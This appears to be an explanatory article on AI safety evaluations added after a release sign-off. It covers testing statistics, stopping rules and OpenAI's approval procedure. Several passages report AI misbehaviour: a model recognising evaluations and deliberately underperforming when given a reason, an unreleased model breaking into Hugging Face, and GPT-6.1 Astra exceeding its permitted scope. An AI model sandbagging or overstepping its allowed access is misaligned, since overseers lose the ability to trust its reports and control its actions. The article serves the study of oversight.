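# Adding safety evaluations after an AI system's assessment is declared complete

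## What it means to close a safety assessment

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They check, for instance, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. When testing stops, staff write up their findings, and someone with the authority to do so approves the model for release. Ideas for further tests keep coming after that, as when a customer sends in a strange transcript or an engineer thinks of an attack that nobody tried. What the company closed when it declared the assessment complete determines whether it may add a test, and what happens to the release decision if that test finds a problem.

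A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do, in order to judge the risk of harm. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. The assessment includes all the evaluations, plus the analysis and reasoning behind a decision about the system. A test score alone does not determine whether a release is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of large AI developers, makes a similar distinction between structured tests and the expert judgement about risk that follows them.

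### One release, from plan to deployment

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2025, is a convenient example because the company published an account of the steps.

Testing of this kind starts from threat models, which describe how a model might contribute to serious harm, including who would misuse it, what stops them today, and which missing skill the model might supply. The developer uses these to derive its test plan and its capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Some developers also write down their questions, scoring rules and statistical analysis before the first test, which makes it harder to search for a welcome answer later.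 However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluators often discover the flaws in a test only while running it, so fixing the plan too early makes those flaws hard to correct.

The next step is to run the evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the document that reports how the company tested the model, describes tests of several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Some had gone through ordinary safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions, without safeguards or the training that teaches a model to refuse. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them, and a helpful-only version lets testers see how much. Testing these versions is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Different snapshots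 did best in different fields, so Anthropic counted the scores of all of them to be cautious.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote up the findings, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff who answers for carrying out the company's safety policy. These two decided that the model could go out under a set of protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. Their decision was the sign-off: the recorded decision by an authorised person or body that the assessment is complete and the system may proceed. Other companies put different people in that seat. At OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group gives guidance, which may include a request for further evaluation, and the company's leadership decides. (OpenAI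 has since set about rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

Two people signed off Opus 4.5, with safeguards they judged appropriate, although its assessment had not clearly ruled out every danger. On the junior-researcher threshold, the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could have ruled out the danger without further argument. The company therefore relied on a survey of 18 of its own staff, all heavy users of the model, none of whom believed it could do a junior researcher's whole job. On biological weapons, Anthropic admitted that the case for ruling out its next threshold was less clear than it would like, partly because it did not understand well enough what a state weapons programme needs. By signing, the two accepted the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing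 and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum lists formal responsibility for accepting this risk among the usual duties of whoever decides.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, compile a Model Report for each of their most advanced models to justify to the regulator, the EU AI Office, why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must measure the risks against tiers they fixed beforehand, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a launch date approaches.

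### Three things that can be complete

When a company announces that an assessment is complete, it may mean that the planned tests have all run, that someone has made the decision the assessment was meant to inform, or that the published record is final. In a simple release, all three happen in the same week and nobody needs to distinguish them, but they can easily happen at different times.

Testing can finish without a decision. Under the European code, a developer that finds a risk too high must add safeguards and repeat the process as many times as necessary. At the end of such a round, the developer has run every planned test, but nobody has signed a decision.

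Developers can also make a decision before the tests are over. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of possible results, then release the model to a limited group while they continue detailed testing. Time pressure is presumably one reason. Comparing a model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, while close testing of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look odd.

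When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it had not settled whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as though it did and applied the matching protections. With those in place, an exact answer would have made little difference to the release, so Anthropic could make its decision without one.

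There can also be more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. A company may have approved a model for its own engineers but not yet decided whether to release it to customers, so "signed off" is only meaningful if the reader knows which use was approved.

The published record of an assessment can change on a different schedule from the assessment itself. Anthropic's changelog for the Opus 4.5 system card has entries from November 24 to December 5, 2025. Of the nine changes, four only fix typing errors or a mislabelled caption. But Anthropic also corrected its account of the data on which it had trained the model for one reasoning benchmark, clarified a point about its training practice, and added a section on WebArena, an evaluation of web use. The changelog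 gives a date for the WebArena write-up but not for the test, which Anthropic may well have run before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected a single phrase about a token budget six days after the date on the cover. None of these edits records a new release decision.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has on public release at that date. A model whose system card is finished is therefore analyzed again every few months for as long as it remains publicly available.

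### Testing, reopening and answering for it

Suppose testers run all sixty evaluations planned for a chatbot called Juniper, and the company's head of safety signs off on it. A week later, a support worker forwards two transcripts. In each, a user talked to Juniper for several hours and then asked how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. Juniper refuses that question at the start of a conversation, but here it seems to have answered. All sixty evaluations used short conversations, but the two transcripts might be a fluke.

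An engineer can write three hundred long conversations, run them, and count how often Juniper gives way. That is an added test, meaning an evaluation that the company runs after sign-off and that was not in the plan the sign-off relied on. Much testing after release is planned, so it doesn't count as added. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve include something on when or how often to evaluate, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also calls for evaluations throughout a model's life (GPAI is general-purpose AI). If Juniper's plan had included a monthly check on long conversations, the engineer would only be doing it early. Tests that the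 company must repeat because it has altered Juniper are not added tests either. They fall under change control, the procedure for recording each change to a system and deciding which tests must run again because of it.

Suppose Juniper gives way in nine of the three hundred conversations. The company has learned something new since the sign-off, but the sign-off stands until someone with authority reopens it, which means treating the decision as undecided again. Reopening does not have to end in a withdrawal. The head of safety might cap the length of conversations, or she might find the nine answers too vague to be of use to anyone and sign off again. She could also reopen the decision based on the two transcripts alone, before the engineer has run anything.

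Both routes have real examples. OpenAI at first thought that its model Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. More evidence and additional evaluations then informed a new decision, and OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. This happened before Astra went to customers, so these were not late tests in the strict sense. At Anthropic, incidents changed a conclusion without anyone needing to schedule a new test first. In July 2026, the company rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, roughly the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as very low. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this danger as low instead. The later rating accompanied newer models, but Anthropic attributed the change to greater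 uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Holding the company to account for the nine failures is a separate question from how Juniper performed on the test. It depends on what the people involved knew when they signed, what they had promised to check, and whether they checked it. If nobody had thought of long conversations, and nobody reasonably would have, the nine failures are bad news but nobody's fault. But if a tester proposed long conversations during planning and a manager cut them to save a week, the manager is accountable for that decision even if all three hundred conversations show no failures.

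Anthropic's policy separates checking procedure from reconsidering decisions. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its conclusions about risk were right. In its Risk Reports, the company must also discuss whether certain past decisions to use models internally still "appear reasonable" given what has come out since. An internal decision can therefore pass the procedural review and still look poor in hindsight, and neither review is a new test of the model.

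### Four possible rules for late tests

A developer or regulator could adopt any of four rules for what the engineer may do with her three hundred conversations. The descriptions below cover only what each rule allows and what it is meant to protect; the arguments over the rules come later.

1. Nothing may be added after sign-off. This protects the finality of the decision, so that everyone who relies on it knows which body of evidence it rests on. The engineer does not run her test, and long conversations wait for the assessment of the next version.

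2. Tests may be added only for risks that nobody could have foreseen before sign-off. Call this the unforeseeable-only limit. It protects the incentive to think hard beforehand, since a team that overlooks a foreseeable risk gets no second chance to test for it. Whether the engineer may go ahead turns on a question about the past. Her colleagues could argue that any chatbot will meet users who talk for hours, or that no one had seen refusals wear off in this way.

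3. Tests may be added on stated grounds, meaning events listed in advance that oblige the developer to reassess, such as an incident or a gain in capability. This protects predictability, because the developer and outsiders know before release what will set off another look. Juniper's case depends on the wording. Two transcripts would be enough under a list that includes "credible reports of a failed refusal", and not under one that requires actual injury.

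4. Tests may be added at any time, for any reason. This protects the chance of catching a failure whenever somebody suspects one. The engineer starts on Monday afternoon.

All four rules are about testing. They don't determine how bad a result must be before the head of safety reopens her decision, or whether anyone is accountable for what a test finds. A company could let its engineers run any test they like and still require strong evidence before it takes Juniper off the market. It could also forbid added tests but reopen the decision as soon as a user is harmed.

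## How evaluators decide that enough testing has been done

Juniper's testers stopped after sixty evaluations because that was how many they had planned. Someone had to choose a number, because a tester can always think of another prompt. Developers stop when they reach the end of a fixed list, when scores fall clearly on one side of a preset threshold, when time runs out, or when attacks on the model stop turning up new failures. Most releases involve a mixture of these.

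### Lists, thresholds and new failures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, requires a suite of automated evaluations for every model it covers. The suite for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, had four tests of biological and chemical ability, three of cyberattack ability and three of the ability to speed up AI research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Outsiders can check such a list item by item. They know, because OpenAI disclosed it, that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one cyber test after having trouble porting the test to its own systems. The weakness of a list is that it becomes outdated. Recent models scored so well on OpenAI's older tests for forbidden content that the company had to write harder ones.

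OpenAI sets thresholds beforehand for the scores that would suggest a model has a dangerous ability. If the model scores below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If it scores above them, the group may recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. GPT-5.4 Thinking met all the cyber thresholds. OpenAI regards high scores on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability, so it could not be certain that the model had it, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Stopping there was sensible, since more testing could have done little except justify weaker safeguards.

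Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how evaluators count its answers. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored above the experts' 80% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct and below it when OpenAI excluded them.

Red teams often have neither a list nor a threshold, so they watch how quickly they find new failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this as the number of distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that attacks a model and then repairs it. Attacks exposed a vulnerability 63.5% of the time before the repair and 4.3% afterwards. Most of the remaining vulnerabilities involved complicated reasoning, or requests where people could disagree about whether the answer was harmful. The low rate is good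 evidence that the repair worked against this attacker, but weaker evidence that it would work against one using different attacks. An automated attacker may also start repeating itself. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of attacks fell by more than a third over twelve rounds while the attacks kept succeeding.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose Juniper's testers send it 1,000 prompts and it handles every one safely. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might be small enough for 1,000 prompts to miss. If the failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

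(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If Juniper handles 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If Juniper then has a million conversations a day, its developer cannot rule out as many as 3,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to three a day, the testers would need a million prompts without a failure.

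Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to public test suites. (Kaur works at the research arm of a security firm.) AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score puts the failure rate below 0.57%. Kaur also calculated how often a flawed model would get a perfect score by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
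|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred prompts are enough to catch a common failure, but they are very unlikely to catch one that happens once in ten thousand conversations. Some kinds of harm are serious enough that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume the prompts are independent. Test writers tend to produce families of prompts by varying a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur finds that with families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a test set carries only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Juniper's 1,000 prompts would then be equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to roughly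 1%. A conversation in which an expert sends a hundred messages counts as only one trial if each message responds to the last reply, because the messages are not independent.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over twenty answers. A single answer agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and it took three answers to reach 95% agreement.

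In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, whereas an ordinary test would record only whether it did. Many prompts that looked safe had a small chance of producing one. Using the ten riskiest prompts in a test set, the researchers fitted a line to how the highest risks grew with the number of prompts, then extended it to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time. Evaluators can learn much more from a small test with this method than with a pass mark, but it assumes that attackers don't adapt and that users resemble the test set.

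### When test prompts are unlike real use

The rule of three also depends on that second assumption. A clean result bounds the failure rate only on prompts like the ones in the test. All of Juniper's evaluations used short conversations, so even a million clean results would not bound its failure rate after several hours of conversation.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The gap is partly by design, because most users aren't asking how to make weapons. A comparison with real attacks would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them, so people relying on public data can't tell whether the suites resemble what attackers send.

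OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on a set of prompts built from cases that earlier models had handled badly. It warns that error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic, so the set could not be used to estimate how often the model would violate policy in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. The result was an estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguard acted, which implies about 466 violations per million outputs.

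The research behind this technique, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that testing a new model on replayed conversations generally outperforms traditional evaluations. OpenAI says one reason is that people build ordinary tests around misbehaviour they already have in mind, in settings where it has already happened. Replayed conversations avoid some of that bias, but they come from users of the previous model, who may have given up on tasks that the new one can do. They are also private, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at whether outside researchers could use public conversations instead.

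The length of test tasks matters as much as their wording. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It advised that evaluations should match the mix and length of the tasks the model does in deployment.

### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

A red team usually finds failures and then wants to know how many kinds it has yet to find. It can estimate the chance that the next probe will find a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of probes. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

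Suppose a red team sends Juniper 2,000 probes and sorts the failures into kinds. Some kinds turn up dozens of times, and six turn up only once. The estimated chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind of failure is 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

It works because any one of the 2,000 probes can be treated as if it had come last. In that position, it would have found something new only if no other probe had found the same kind, which is true of six of them. If the next probe comes from the same source as the others, its chance of finding something new should also be about 6 in 2,000.

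At 0.3%, the team should expect a new kind about once in every 333 probes, and up to six more if it sends another 2,000. (That this matches Juniper's 0.3% from the rule of three is a coincidence of the numbers. The rule of three limits how often a model fails at all, while Good-Turing estimates how often testing still turns up something new.)

Marcel Böhme brought the method into software testing with *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for species. The testing is done by a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs. A species might be a path through the code, and the fuzzer counts the paths it has taken only once to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new one. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate after twelve hours was 7 in a million, and a new path appeared about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the wait was about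 fifteen minutes. These figures help a security researcher decide whether to leave the fuzzer running overnight. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if the fuzzer has found no bugs, the chance of discovering a new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

Researchers have since applied the estimate to language models in several ways:

- *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it in an analysis of arbitrary facts, such as those that a model met only once in training.
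- *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) puts the same question about oil producers to a model fifteen times and estimates how much of the range of possible answers has not appeared yet.
- *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tracks how quickly new items stop appearing as sampling continues.

None of these counts the failures that a red team finds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) comes closest to a release decision. It estimates how much of a system's operating conditions its data barely covers. Pal and colleagues tested the method on movement sensors and hospital records, and remark that few people have connected this kind of estimate to deployment risk.

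The method is harder to apply to red-teaming than to fuzzing. A fuzzer can detect whether two inputs took the same path, but somebody has to decide whether two bad answers from Juniper are the same kind of failure. If the team counts every rewording as a separate kind, many more kinds will appear only once, and the estimate will rise even though Juniper hasn't changed. Pal and colleagues had this problem with their sensors. When they described people's movements in finer detail, the number of distinct states went from 14 to 78 and the estimated gap in coverage grew.

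Six is also a small number, and repeating the same testing might have produced three or ten. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about when to stop repeating a procedure that sorts data into groups, warns that a rule based on Good-Turing alone can stop too early when the sample is small. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind could be a rude joke or a working recipe for nerve gas. A red team can reasonably use the estimate as a reason to continue, but it justifies stopping only if a second attacker with different habits also finds nothing new.

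### Whether one more evaluation is worth running

None of these methods takes account of what a test costs. For that, decision theorists calculate the value of information. One more evaluation is worth running if

chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the test + cost of the delay.

Suppose that before Juniper's release someone proposes the test with three hundred long conversations. It would cost $20,000 to run and delay the launch by three days at $50,000 a day, for a total of $170,000. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that Juniper has a serious flaw in long conversations. The test would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, and the head of safety would then hold the release half the time, so there is a 4% chance that the test changes the decision. If holding the release would avoid a loss of $10 million, the test is worth $400,000, which is more than it costs, and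 the team should run it.

People tend to misjudge the chance that a test will change the release decision. Even a test that is almost certain to find something has no value if the head of safety would release Juniper whatever it found. This is roughly why Anthropic could release Opus 5 with the question of its chemical and biological risks still open.

A test that was rightly left out of the plan can be worth adding as soon as the product is out, even if the product hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new. Suppose the team now puts the chance of a flaw at 2.5%. The chance that the test changes the decision drops to 1%, which makes the test worth $100,000, so the team skips it and launches on Friday. On Monday somebody proposes it again. The test now costs only $20,000 because there is no launch to delay. Some of the harm may happen before anyone acts, so assume that pulling Juniper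 now would avoid a loss of $5 million. At 1%, the test is worth $50,000, and the team should run it.

The formula is hard to apply to catastrophes. If the loss is $10 billion, the $170,000 test pays for itself at a 1-in-59,000 chance of changing the decision, and nobody can estimate a chance that small. Nearly every test is worth running by this standard, so it is more useful to compare tests that compete for the same staff. The simple version of the formula also leaves out false alarms, which can hold back a sound model and become more likely when a team keeps looking at its results.

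Kaur uses similar reasoning to decide how large a test should be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. A test with no failures must then cut those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means failing once in 100 prompts and "safe" means half that rate, this takes 915 prompts in a row without a failure. If "unsafe" means failing once in 10,000 prompts, and "safe" is still half that rate, it takes 92,097. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators of language models that write software choose the number of runs based on the precision they want and the price of each run, rather than following a fixed rule such as "always run the benchmark 100 times".

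### Testing against a deadline

Delay looks most harmful to a company in a race. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relates an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety testing, now gave testers days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one who called the change reckless. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times story was based on eight people familiar with the matter and described testing that was less thorough and had fewer resources, as well as less time.

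Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had allowed the company to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI issued a few days after the story makes the same case in more detail. Models now come out more often, so the company wants automated evaluations that can keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check that those evaluations still measure the right thing.

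The reply is fair for automated tests, because the rule of three depends on the number of prompts, and a company with enough computers can run 100,000 in an afternoon. It is much less convincing for expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, which can go only as fast as the people doing them. OpenAI turns to these tests when the automated scores are unclear. Less than a week is within the Frontier Model Forum's range for close testing, but the Forum also advises developers to allow time for unexpected findings and for consulting experts, and a few days leaves little time for either.

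### Why even a good assessment is provisional

More time would have helped those testers, but it could not have made their answer final. In its framework, OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do. If one tester gets Juniper to write a working cyberattack, that shows Juniper can do it, but if forty testers fail, Juniper may be unable to do it or they may not have found the right approach.

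Ways of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving while the model stays the same. Better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, can enable an old model to do more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists other things that could bring out behaviour its tests missed, including further training, longer runs and new kinds of interaction. Results also depend on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of sixteen tries, so a tester who stopped at three might have recorded a failure.

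The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.4 Thinking and found signs in 21.3% of its reasoning that it recognised the situation as an evaluation. When Apollo gave the model a reason to underperform, its accuracy on a question set dropped by six percentage points, though it did not underperform without an explicit goal. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate in place of the measured score.

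OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. This is the right policy because evaluation results are a lower bound on what a model can do. A sign-off that was justified when it was given can therefore prove wrong a year later, even if no one made a mistake.

When testers fail to elicit a dangerous ability, they can at least find out how strongly that suggests the model lacks it. Kaur suggests running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. If the testers elicit it there nine times in ten, and rarely report it in models that lack it, then failing to find it in a new model is strong evidence that it is absent. If they elicit it only one time in ten, the failure is weak evidence. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none publish the result.

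## Who signs off, and who can demand more tests

After an assessment is declared complete, an engineer, an outside expert or a board member might still ask the company to test Juniper on three hundred long conversations before releasing it to customers. Few of them can require the company to run the test, and fewer can delay the release until the results are in. Most of these powers come from developers' own safety policies, which the developers can rewrite. A few come from law or contract.

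### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's rules are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. They apply to any new or updated release that might plausibly reach one of the company's capability thresholds, unless an earlier review of safeguards already addresses the risk. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This committee of leaders from across OpenAI is also involved in most of the procedure.

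1. Before deployment, staff run the automated evaluations. They send the group a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that should affect how the group reads them.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It then recommends the matching safeguards or no further action, or asks for a deep dive if it needs more evidence.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and any gaps in the information.
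4. The group decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review that decision and require reports on it. The board can reverse it.

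The group can therefore ask for more testing twice, once about what the model can do and once about whether the safeguards work. Three hundred long conversations would be a natural request at the fourth step, because they test whether refusals hold up. (A real Juniper would probably never get that far. The framework is for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a recipe for toxic gas from cleaning products would be a matter for OpenAI's other safety work.)

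However, the group cannot hold up the release while it waits for an answer. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. If the chair wants the long-conversation test but the chief executive wants to launch on Friday, Juniper launches on Friday. One advantage is that an identifiable person accepts the risk and can't blame a committee afterwards. But the person who can refuse more tests also appoints the people whose job is to ask for them.

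OpenAI also commits the group to strive for further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. Asking for targeted tests is sensible, since three hundred long conversations answer a specific question and another month of general red-teaming may not. "Non-disruptive" is harder to defend, because leadership already has every reason to care about the launch date. If the group also discounts its own requests for causing delay, the delay counts against them twice. The group would still request a quick automated test, but it might never propose a two-month laboratory study to the chief executive, even if that study were the only way to settle the question.

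On paper, the board is the stronger check. The framework doesn't limit its power to the period before release, so it could order tests of a model that customers are already using. The framework also provides a fast track through the advisory group for a risk that develops rapidly, for instance because people's understanding of a model's safety has changed. But board members have to find out that there is something to review. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes". Employees can report suspected violations and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. None of this lets a doubtful tester stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that some of its expert testers felt was slightly off.

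Outsiders see less than employees do. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying, but not the advisory group's recommendation. A reader of a system card usually cannot tell whether the group asked for another test or whether leadership refused.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. The company must document why it considers those risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The document refers to the earlier Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

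### Whether version 2 is still in force

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, says the company was concerned because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

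OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by late November. When it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, it cited the framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement of Version 2. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its newer practices. Outsiders therefore have to judge OpenAI's decisions against Version 2, although staff may already be following newer rules in private.

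In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also wrote that, at that level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Astra reached the level before the update came out. OpenAI described the safeguards it required in the same post that announced the rating, which may well satisfy the second commitment. But a company that writes the standard after a model has reached the level can adjust it to suit that model, which is what fixing thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

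In the most detailed account of the newer practice, dated November 18, 2026, OpenAI describes a safety review that a model must pass to enter each of three stages. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. Before and during internal use, staff test the model's alignment and watch its behaviour closely. For customer use, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse.

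Each of the three reviews has its own sign-off, so a test can be late for one but still in time for another. Suppose OpenAI clears Juniper for its own staff in March and plans to release it in May. If an engineer thinks of the long-conversation test in April, it is an addition to the March assessment, but there is still time to include it in the plan for May. The company can run it without admitting a mistake or withdrawing anything from customers. But it has to ask whether staff should keep using Juniper in the meantime, and reviewers who consider only the May release could easily skip that question.

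The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for the earlier reviews. The model did its damage during testing, before any customer had it, so a review just before public release would have come too late. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. If OpenAI adopts the rule, a tester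 with doubts will be able to object during training, when a flaw may be easier to fix.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. Reuters, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had permission to work in. OpenAI's own November account of its safety reviews also discusses holding the model back, but the October date and the description of the test results given here come from the press reports.

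A capability threshold would not have caught the reported problem, which was about behaviour. A model can score the same as its predecessor on every test of hacking ability and still be more likely to use that ability where nobody asked it to. Version 2 addresses this in the Safeguards Report, where OpenAI has to argue that a highly capable model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. It can argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it if it didn't, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. OpenAI gives trying to escape a container as an example of evidence against the first argument. If the press reports are right, GPT-6.1 Astra had badly weakened that argument, and OpenAI would have had to rely on monitoring and restricted access, a few months after it had failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

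This is real evidence that the gate can work. OpenAI accepted the loss even though its flagship model was close to release, competitors were releasing their own, and the company could have explained the test result away or covered it with a warning in the system card.

OpenAI's decision to stop is weaker evidence about what it would do in a quieter year. After a summer of incidents, releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been commercially as well as technically reckless. The decision also came before sign-off, when stopping meant a delay and some lost revenue. If the same result had appeared a month after release, the company would have had to take a product away from customers who had built their work around it, and would have been much more tempted to call the test unrepresentative.

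### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

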